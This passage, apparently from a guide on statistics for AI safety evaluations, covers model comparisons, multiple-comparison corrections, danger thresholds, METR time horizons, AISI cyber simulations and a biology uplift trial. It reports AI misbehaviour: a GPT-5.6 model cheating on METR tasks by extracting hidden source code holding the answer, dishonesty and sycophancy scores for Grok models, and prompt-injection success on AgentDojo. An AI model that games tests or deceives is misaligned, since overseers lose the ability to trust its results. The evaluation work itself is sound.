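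Prediction-powered inference with separate human grades for each model at least got the direction right. It estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead, but its confidence interval, which started at 5.9, did not contain the true difference. Fiedler concludes that when J is this low, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than look for a better formula.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. A difference near zero isn't enough to justify a shared check sample. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were practically equal. Measuring J separately also requires human grades for each system, so sharing a sample then saves much less grading.

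An evaluator who can get human grades for a random sample of the current answers should therefore use prediction-powered inference. If only an earlier check sample exists, the evaluator can fall back on the older formula, but this requires evidence that the grader makes the same errors on the new system. There is particular reason to doubt this in a safety test, because a new model may phrase its refusals differently or give harmful details in a form that is new to the grader.

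None of these papers tests a correction on related prompts, although a grader that misjudges one version of a request will probably misjudge the others. One workable approach is to give every answer a corrected score, which starts as λ times its machine grade. For answers that people also graded, the score adds (n/h) × (human grade − λ × machine grade). The average of these scores is the prediction-powered estimate. Applying the clustered formula to them gives a standard error that accounts for both related prompts and grader errors, but it will be too small if there are only a handful of templates.

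## Comparing two models, or a score with a danger threshold

Readers usually want to compare a safety score with something, such as the previous model's score or a limit the developer promised not to exceed. The interval around a single score isn't enough to compare two models, and only one end of the interval matters when comparing a score with a limit.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose model A passes 350 of 500 items (70%) and model B passes 380 of 500 (76%). Their 95% intervals are 66.0% to 74.0% and 72.3% to 79.7%. Many readers would take the overlap to mean that the models may be equally good.

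To check, the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference. For two independent samples it is

SE_diff = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Here the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.91²) = 2.80 points. The 6-point difference is 2.14 standard errors from zero, which Miller calls its z-score. Equally good models would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 ± 5.5, or 0.5 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero.

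The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both scores were off by their full margins in opposite directions. In this example, the intervals would separate only at a difference of 7.8 points, although 5.5 is enough for significance. With equal standard errors, waiting for the intervals to separate is equivalent to using a significance level of 0.6% instead of 5%. Checking whether one model's score falls inside the other's interval is too lenient, since it would wrongly indicate a difference between two equally good models about 17% of the time.

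### Pairing the items

If both models answered the same 500 items, the evaluator can usually get a narrower interval. Miller's formula for paired data subtracts a term for the correlation r between the two models' item scores:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

| Correlation r | 95% margin (points) | Interval for the 6-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | ±5.5 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
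| 0.3 | ±4.6 | 1.4 to 10.6 |
| 0.5 | ±3.9 | 2.1 to 9.9 |
| 0.7 | ±3.0 | 3.0 to 9.0 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular tests, so comparing two models question by question measures their difference more precisely without extra data. Refusal tests may have different correlations, so the evaluator should calculate the correlation from the results.

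Pass-or-fail scores show why pairing narrows the interval. With r = 0.5, model B alone passes about 65 items and model A alone passes about 35. On the other 400 items both pass or both fail, so those items, and whatever made them easy or hard, cancel out of the difference, leaving only the 100 *discordant* items. Pairing would widen the interval if the correlation were negative, for example if each developer had patched the half of the test that the other neglected. Anyone with only the two published totals must use the unpaired formula, as Bowyer and colleagues note.

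### McNemar's test on a small safety test

Suppose an old model gives 12 harmful responses to 300 prompts and a new one gives 6 to the same prompts. Three prompts get harmful responses from both models, nine from the old model only, and three from the new model only.

McNemar's test uses only the 12 discordant prompts. If the models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is as likely to go against one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.15. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the less cautious "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. This version gives p = 0.09, which leads to the same conclusion.

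The developer should report "no difference established". "No difference" would be wrong because the interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 0.4. "Halved" would also be wrong because an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the harm rates runs from 0.22 to 1.11, so the true change could be a cut of more than three quarters or a slight increase. The same proportions on 500 prompts, with 15 discordant in one direction and 5 in the other, would give p = 0.04.

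The interval for the change comes from Douglas Bonett and Robert Price's method, which adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of prompts before applying the normal formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that none of the non-Bayesian methods they tried for paired data had adequate coverage in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian simulation. In the later evalstats simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, which deteriorated beyond about 125 items. The Bonett-Price interval is therefore the better choice for 300 prompts.

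McNemar's test uses the number of prompts that each model failed and the other passed, which two totals are not enough to determine. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports that harmful compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% with Grok 4.5 to 3.9%. If each model answered the standard 313 prompts once, that is roughly 5 harmful answers from Grok 4.5 and 12 from Grok 4.6. The p-value is 0.016 if Grok 4.6 failed on the same five prompts and seven more, but 0.14 if the two models failed on entirely different prompts. SpaceXAI doesn't report how many prompts both models failed, or a confidence interval.

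The company also writes that Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably, based partly on a drop in compliance from 1.10% to 0.93% on its broad set of harmful requests. Unless the two models' results are paired prompt by prompt, a difference that small is statistically significant only with about 27,000 prompts per model.

### Twenty harm categories at once

A developer who compares two equally safe models in 20 independent harm categories, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). About half of the false alarms would look like improvements, which are tempting to publish.

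The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category needs p ≤ 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

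Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Their method limits the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared. Evaluators rank the categories from smallest p-value to largest, find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and declare a difference in every category up to and including that rank.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Without a correction, the developer would declare five differences. Benjamini and Hochberg's method keeps the first four, and Holm's keeps only the first, because the second p-value, 0.004, is above 0.05/19.

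The number of pairwise tests grows faster than the number of models. For example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The evalstats paper considers the Bonferroni correction too cautious here because all the comparisons share the same items. For 30 or more items, it favours the Romano-Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for the correlation between tests.

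All of these corrections make real differences harder to find. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has 41% power at the 0.25% level. Suppose that in the biological weapons category, the new model gives harmful answers to nine prompts that the old one refused, and refuses only one prompt that the old one answered harmfully. The p-value is 0.02. If none of the other 19 categories shows a notable difference, this result is not significant under any of the methods above.

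How much to correct for multiple comparisons should depend on the harm that a false positive or a missed change would do. A false alarm about biological weapons leads to another test on new prompts, whereas a missed increase may give users dangerous help. The developer should therefore name the most dangerous categories before the run, test each for an increase without correction, and retest any that show one. A correction is appropriate when the developer claims that particular categories improved, because a false positive would make the model look safer than it is.

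### A score near a limit

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the new model completes 22 of 50. Its score of 44% is below the 50% threshold, but the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 58%, so the true rate could be above or below it.

Comparisons with a danger threshold should use the end of the confidence interval that indicates more danger. For a dangerous capability or a harm rate, this is the upper end, and the developer can claim that the score is below the limit only if the upper end is below it. For a safeguard that must block at least 95% of attacks, the lower end of the interval for the block rate has to be above 95%.

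Some evaluators may prefer to call a capability dangerous only when the lower end of the confidence interval passes the limit. That rule makes small tests less likely to flag a dangerous capability. With ten tasks and a limit of 50%, a model would have to complete nine before the lower end of its Clopper-Pearson interval passed the limit.

One objection to the cautious rule is that models would fail nearly every small test. With 50 tasks and a one-sided 5% error rate, a model counts as below the 50% limit only if it completes 18 or fewer. A model with a true completion rate of 44% would do so about 16% of the time, so the developer would usually add safeguards that the policy didn't require.

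The objection is right that the rule has a drawback, but the uncertainty exists whether or not the rule accounts for it. The developer can enlarge the test. With about 430 tasks, a model with a true rate of 44% would clear the limit roughly 80% of the time. If new tasks are too expensive, the developer can publish the risk it accepts and its reason for going ahead, so that others can judge whether the risk is acceptable. With a uniform prior, for example, a score of 22 out of 50 leaves a 20% probability that the true rate is above 50%. Failing to clear a limit is also not evidence of having crossed it, so a report should have a third verdict, such as "not determined", and the policy should specify in advance what happens after that verdict.

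### Grok 4.1 and the limit of one in two

A real score has come this close to a published limit. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers. The score came from 1,000 questions on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. xAI's December framework (2025) makes deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The August version had the same limit, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

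The card gives no interval. The Wilson interval is 45.9% to 52.1%, so Grok 4.1's score met the limit, but the model would have failed a rule based on the interval's upper end. xAI could reply that the limit concerns MASK's own questions, not a wider population, so only the variation between repeated answers to the same question matters. Even then, the margin of error would be smaller than the one-point gap between the score and the limit only if that variation made up less than about a tenth of the total variance.

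The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that both versions of Grok 4.1 were less honest than Grok 4, which had scored 0.43 on a scale where higher scores mean less honesty. If Grok 4 also answered 1,000 questions, the unpaired interval for the increase to 0.49 is 1.6 to 10.4 points, which supports the reported decline in honesty. For the version that answers directly, which scored 0.46, the interval runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 7.4. A paired analysis with a correlation of 0.6 would make this smaller increase significant too, but it requires the item-level results.

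A confidence interval can't correct for a badly chosen measure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the MASK honesty benchmark is almost unrelated to the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A limit also loses its meaning when the scoring rule changes. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, and dishonesty on the revised test was 1.9%, so a limit of 50% would be far too loose.

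### No less safe than the last model

Developers often claim that a new model is no less safe than its predecessor. A *non-inferiority test* requires positive evidence for this claim. The developer chooses a margin, the largest increase in the harm rate it would accept, and makes the claim only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the new model's harm rate minus the old model's is below that margin. A non-significant difference doesn't support the claim, because a very small test would nearly always produce one.

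In the example with 12 and 6 harmful responses, the upper end of the interval is a rise of 0.4 points. This is enough to conclude that the new model is less than 1 point worse, but not that it is better. If both models had given six harmful responses, four of them on prompts where the other model's response was not harmful, the interval would be ±2.1 points. The new model would then fail a 1-point margin despite having the same score as the old one. An equally safe model would need to be tested on about 2,100 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

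The developer must set the margin before the run, based on the consequences of extra harm. A margin of 1 percentage point allows a 50% increase in harm if the old rate was 2%. Small increases in harm can also accumulate. If each of five releases is 1 point worse than the last, all five could pass while the harm rate rises by 5 points. Comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or adding an absolute limit on the harm rate, prevents this.

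A developer that requires non-inferiority in all 20 harm categories needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model that is unacceptably worse in any category has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. But the requirement is hard to meet, since a model with a 90% chance of passing in each category has only a 12% chance of passing in all 20 if the categories are independent.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) concludes that with safeguards the model does not "pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". This is a non-inferiority claim without a margin or any intervals. On AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out malicious tasks, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.30, whereas the Grok 4.1 card gave 0.14 and 0.04 for that model's two versions. The success rate of hidden-instruction attacks on AgentDojo was 0.33, up from 0.05 and 0.01. The newer card doesn't print these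 earlier scores, and the test settings may have changed between the two. But even with only 100 tasks per model, the interval for a rise from 0.14 to 0.30 would start at almost 5 points. Other results improved, including the rate of sabotage in xAI's automated audit, so the overall conclusion depends on how xAI weighed the different risks.

### From numerical limits to overall judgment

The risk-acceptance rules that xAI (2026) adopted in June omit both the MASK limit and the earlier limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries. They call for a "margin of security" and an overall judgment based partly on how reliable the evaluation methods were. This margin could cover sampling error if the rules specified its size. For the 50 dangerous tasks above, it would mean acting on any score above 36% to protect a limit of 50%. SpaceXAI's biology and chemistry results for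 Grok 4.6 state that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds, but give neither the thresholds nor confidence intervals.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026 also puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary. One reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. The decision about the model's autonomy rested mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had judged the model to be below the threshold, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree, by the one-sided 95% bound.

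Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Consistent results like these are evidence of a real difference, because if two models were equally capable, a given one would score lower on all of five independent tests only 3% of the time. But if the earlier judgment about Mythos 5 was wrong, the conclusion about the new model could be wrong too. The argument is also weaker when the two models are close in capability. In July, Anthropic described the research abilities of Claude Opus 5 as comparable to those of Mythos 5, and it also relied on its view that Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

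*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that some of Anthropic's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. However, Anthropic reached a more cautious verdict in at least one case. It now rates catastrophic alignment risk as "low" rather than "very low", a change it had discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. It attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

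## Long agent tasks and human trials with few observations

The evaluations closest to severe harm test whether a model can take over a company's network, do days of software work unaided or help a novice make a virus. They have the fewest observations because each observation takes hours of computing, expert time or laboratory work. One attempt at a simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can use 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads and writes. The research non-profit METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a model through its software tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, a total of roughly 22,600 hours.

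More realistic tests will cost even more. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for cyber tests with active defenders but describes them as significantly more complex and expensive.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

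Each whole attempt counts as one trial, so n is 10. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test compares two such counts without a normal approximation. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, chance alone would give the earlier one three or fewer of those nine about 18% of the time. Doubling this, as in McNemar's test, gives p = 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 for the difference to be significant. Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% power takes about 40 attempts per checkpoint.

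AISI had a second reason for describing the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. The newer checkpoint finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. If the earlier checkpoint also made ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test that combines both simulations gives p ≈ 0.07. The improvement is likely, but 40 attempts are too few to establish it.

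### Whether it can be done, and how often

A single success proves that the model can complete the attack under the test's conditions. That claim needs no interval because it would remain true even if the next 90 attempts failed. AISI accordingly concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody has given it network access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI doesn't extend the claim to well-defended systems.

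Failures are much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than successes are that it can. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. AISI was suitably careful in the April report on Cooling Tower, noting that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

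The success rate per attempt matters much more if the first failure alerts the defenders than if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Even at a success rate of 11%, the lower end of the interval for 3 successes in 10 trials, an attacker who can try ten times unnoticed has better than a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

The rate also depends on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on the same two simulations, found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no observed plateau. The rate of 3 of 10 therefore applies to a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget to raise it.

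All ten attempts repeat the same item, so these intervals apply only to this network. AISI's sample of two networks is too small for any formula to give a useful interval for company networks in general.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tests have many more items. The current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own.

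METR runs each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. As METR (2026) explained in March, the curve assumes that the chance of success depends on the human time t in this way:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to the values METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the model would succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

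METR calculates the interval with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each resample, METR draws families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits a new curve to the result. Because METR resamples the tasks as well as the attempts, the interval applies to a wider population of similar tasks, unlike the intervals for AISI's simulations.

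METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. This was before a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On the previous set of tasks, the estimate was 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The newer set has 31 tasks that take a human at least eight hours, up from 14, which lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

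In a post about the method's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that these wide error bars should be taken seriously. One of the method's main authors wrote there that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, as in other paired tests.

### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. "At least" means that the tasks are too short to measure the model properly, but a reader could mistake 16 hours for the lower confidence limit, which is 8.5 hours. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in early September the tracker listed no newer estimate.

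The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The bootstrap treats every human time as exact, so its interval does not include this error.

AISI has the same difficulty with a separate set of short cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. With so few tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate on similar tasks is still 39%. AISI limits the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because their success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon.

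Measuring time horizons at higher reliability requires more tasks. METR says that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths, which matches the roughly 300 trials without a failure needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly graded would also have to be far below 1%. If it were 2%, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

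### When the model cheats

The scoring rule affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than the sample did. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

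| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the standard interval is 3.5 times the estimate, but counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Both alternative estimates lie outside the standard interval. A report that gave only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would leave out the largest source of uncertainty.

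A cheating attempt doesn't reveal whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Scoring it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have, and scoring it as a success assumes the model could have. Discarding the attempt avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, the ones that put an upper limit on the horizon. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

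Repeating the tasks wouldn't settle the matter if the model kept cheating at the same rate. Rewording them might, since METR believes the prompts and exact instructions affect how often models cheat. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

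Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

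The main outcome, which the team registered beforehand, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. With the models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The low completion rates explain the wide interval. The team had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample size that would give 90% power to detect that difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with 80% power would need more than 300 people in each group.

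The observed success rate was lower with the models, but two more successes in that group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. So the trial can't show that the models hindered people.

### What the trial rules out

The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, which excludes the 21.6-point rise the team had planned for. But the planned rise was also a ratio of 2.15, and the interval for the ratio includes that value. The trial therefore excludes the expected benefit when it is measured as a difference but not when it is measured as a ratio, so a report should give both intervals.

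Cell culture was the most promising single task, with 68.8% success with the models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues' claim that access to the models improved cell culture performance is too strong. The second comparison selects people by their attendance after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable. It is also one of several one-sided tests, and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. The group with the models did finish this task about six days sooner, which is some further support for the claim.

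After the trial, the team combined all five tasks in a statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that the language models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. A large average benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely for novices like these, but the interval runs from a slightly lower success rate to more than double. The result does not limit what newer models or more skilled users could achieve. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

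### Credit for partial progress

A pass-or-fail score counts an attempt that reaches step 31 of 32 as a failure, the same as one that stops at step 2. Partial credit distinguishes them. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, over ten attempts each. Mythos Preview finished the attack three times and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but that difference is too small to separate the two models statistically (p = 0.21). The six-step gap in average progress is large enough to separate them if the standard deviation between attempts, assumed equal for both models, is below about 6.4 steps.

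AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest attempts instead of a standard deviation. For ten roughly normally distributed results, that range averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so a range under 20 steps for each model would suggest a real difference. The range is not a confidence interval, and it tends to widen as an evaluator adds attempts.

The number of trials is still ten. Multiplying by 32 to get 320 observations would be wrong, because an attempt can't reach the later steps without completing the earlier ones. Averaging over steps also gives every step equal weight. A defender may care only about the last few steps, and a model could improve greatly on the early steps without ever reaching the last few.

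Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the 22, more people reached the step with the models than without them. These results are far from independent, because anyone who reached a late step also counts at every earlier one, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The team's *ordinal regression*, which uses the furthest step each person reached, gave a probability of 81% to 96% that the models helped, depending on the task.

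That regression assumes the models multiply the odds of getting past every step in a task by the same factor. The DNA assembly results give some reason to doubt this, because more people produced at least one nearly correct piece of DNA with the models than without them (28.6% against 23.7%), but slightly fewer finished the task. If the models mainly help people get started, measuring progress through the steps will overstate how much they help people reach the dangerous result.

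### Pooling several tasks

The 1.42 comes from a hierarchical model like the one for groups of related prompts, but here the tasks' effects share a distribution, so estimates for tasks with few successes also use data from the other tasks. For the three core tasks together, the estimate rose from 0.79 to 1.32, and its interval narrowed from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35.

This extra precision depends on language models helping to a similar degree with each task. The apparent disadvantage became an apparent benefit partly because of tasks outside the core sequence and partly because most people who completed one core task did not complete all three. If language models are good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at choosing DNA fragments, success at the first is weak evidence about the second. The participants' chat records suggest such a difference, because the models often gave wrong sequences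 for DNA assembly.

A stronger assumption, that the models multiplied the success rate by exactly the same factor in all five tasks, gives an interval less than a fifth as wide as the hierarchical one. Weighting the five published ratios by their precision then gives about 1.12, with an interval of roughly 0.98 to 1.28. Nearly two thirds of the weight comes from a preliminary pipetting exercise, where most people succeeded anyway, and few readers would accept its result as a guide to the models' effect on making a virus. The calculation also ignores the fact that the same people did every task.

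With only five tasks, the prior for the variation between them affects the results, as it does with five prompt templates. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of their statistical model and found that the combined estimates were broadly consistent, though the results for single tasks differed. An evaluator who pools should choose the statistical model before seeing the data and publish the separate task results as well. AISI couldn't usefully pool its two network simulations, because two are too few to estimate how much networks differ.

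### Sensitivity tables

A *sensitivity table* repeats the calculation under other defensible choices and prints the results together. METR's March post did this for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |
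| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5.3 hours |

The second row credits the model with better results than it achieved, yet its horizon falls. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. An evaluator who saw only the 12-hour figure and its interval could not tell that this had happened.

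All the alternatives in the table lower the estimate, which suggests that the standard figure is too high. Bootstrapping can't show this, since every resample uses the same curve and the same human times. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its intervals, but those intervals were very wide. The adjustment for human times is also uncertain, since METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

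A sensitivity table requires no new observations and no shared distribution. However, it relies on the listed alternatives including the ones that matter, and it gives no probability for any row. An evaluator could also make a result look robust by listing only harmless variations, so the evaluation plan should contain the list. For an agent test, the list should cover at least how cheating is treated, the computing budget and any tasks the model may have seen in training.

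## What to print beside the score

Most readers see an evaluation's result as a percentage in a table or summary, without the data behind it. They can check or reuse that percentage only if the evaluator prints enough information next to it.

### One complete entry

The entry below is for the chatbot that gave 12 harmful answers to 400 prompts. The evaluator made the prompts by wording each of 40 template requests in ten ways. We assume that four of the templates produced three harmful answers each. The details of the model, the grading and the run are fictitious.

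| Field | Entry | What readers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 12 harmful of 400 (3%) | Calculate an interval, pool the result or compare it with another |
| Trial | One prompt | Tell prompts from answers or whole attacks |
| Groups | 40 templates, 10 wordings each; 3 harmful answers from each of 4 templates | Allow for related prompts |
| Repeats | One answer per prompt | Tell a rate per answer from a rate per prompt |
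| Interval | 1.2% to 7.3% (95%, two-sided, Wilson, effective sample size 143) | See the sampling error and how the evaluator calculated it |
| Scoring rule | Harmful if the answer contains a usable step towards the harm | Know what the evaluator counted |
| Grader | Two people read every answer and disagreed on 8; a third counted 4 of those as harmful | Judge how far grading errors could move the score |
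| System | Model A, version of 14 August 2026, developer's own service, safeguards on | Know whether the score applies to the product they use |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, no system prompt | Repeat the test |
| Missing data | 420 prompts planned, 20 excluded before the run; 7 requests timed out and succeeded on a second try | Check for selective reporting |
| Dates | Run on 1–3 September 2026 with version 1.2 of the prompts | Match the score to later versions of the model or the test |
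| Claim | Applies to English requests of the kinds in these templates, with one attempt each; not to other languages or persistent attackers | See where the score stops applying |

One more field states whether the result is final or provisional.

The effective sample size again assumes ρ = 0.2. Printing the unadjusted interval (1.7% to 5.2%) as well shows readers how much the related prompts widen the interval.

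### Counts before percentages

If an evaluator has room for only one thing beside the percentage, it should be the number of harmful answers and the number of prompts. A bare "3%" could mean 1 harmful answer to 33 prompts, which has a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 15%. With both counts, readers who disagree with the evaluator's choice of interval can calculate their own. The counts for each template are almost as useful. Forty small numbers fit on one line, and readers can calculate the clustered standard error from them alone.

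Printing the inputs to a calculation also lets readers find mistakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users meet each kind of harm by multiplying how common requests for it are in real use by the share of those requests that a model answers. The paper's table gives about 1.15% of all queries for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content. But recalculating from the refusal rates and frequencies in the same table gives 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses their order.

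A percentage without counts can leave readers unable to tell how it was calculated. For example, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card reports StrongREJECT scores of 1.5% and 3.9%. No whole number of harmful answers to the standard 313 prompts gives either figure; the closest are five (1.6%) and twelve (3.8%). The scores must therefore come from several answers per prompt, partial credit or a different number of prompts, and each of these would need a different confidence interval.

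When the evaluator runs each item several times, the results for each item matter too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study that ran every task five times, points out that two AI agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. An operator can fix or block the tasks that an agent always fails, but can't do this if the agent fails on different tasks each time. The average score doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

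### Scoring rules, graders and missing runs

A score can depend heavily on a debatable scoring rule even when its confidence interval is narrow. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified applicants whose names suggested different races. For each ranking, they divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. By a common rule in employment law, a ratio below 0.8 indicates discrimination, and 55.4% of the rankings fell below that threshold (interval 54.1% to 56.7%). With a threshold of 0.666, which they based on statistical significance, the share was 20.7% (19.7% to 21.8%). Changing the threshold moved the result by about 35 percentage points, while both intervals are less than 3 points wide.

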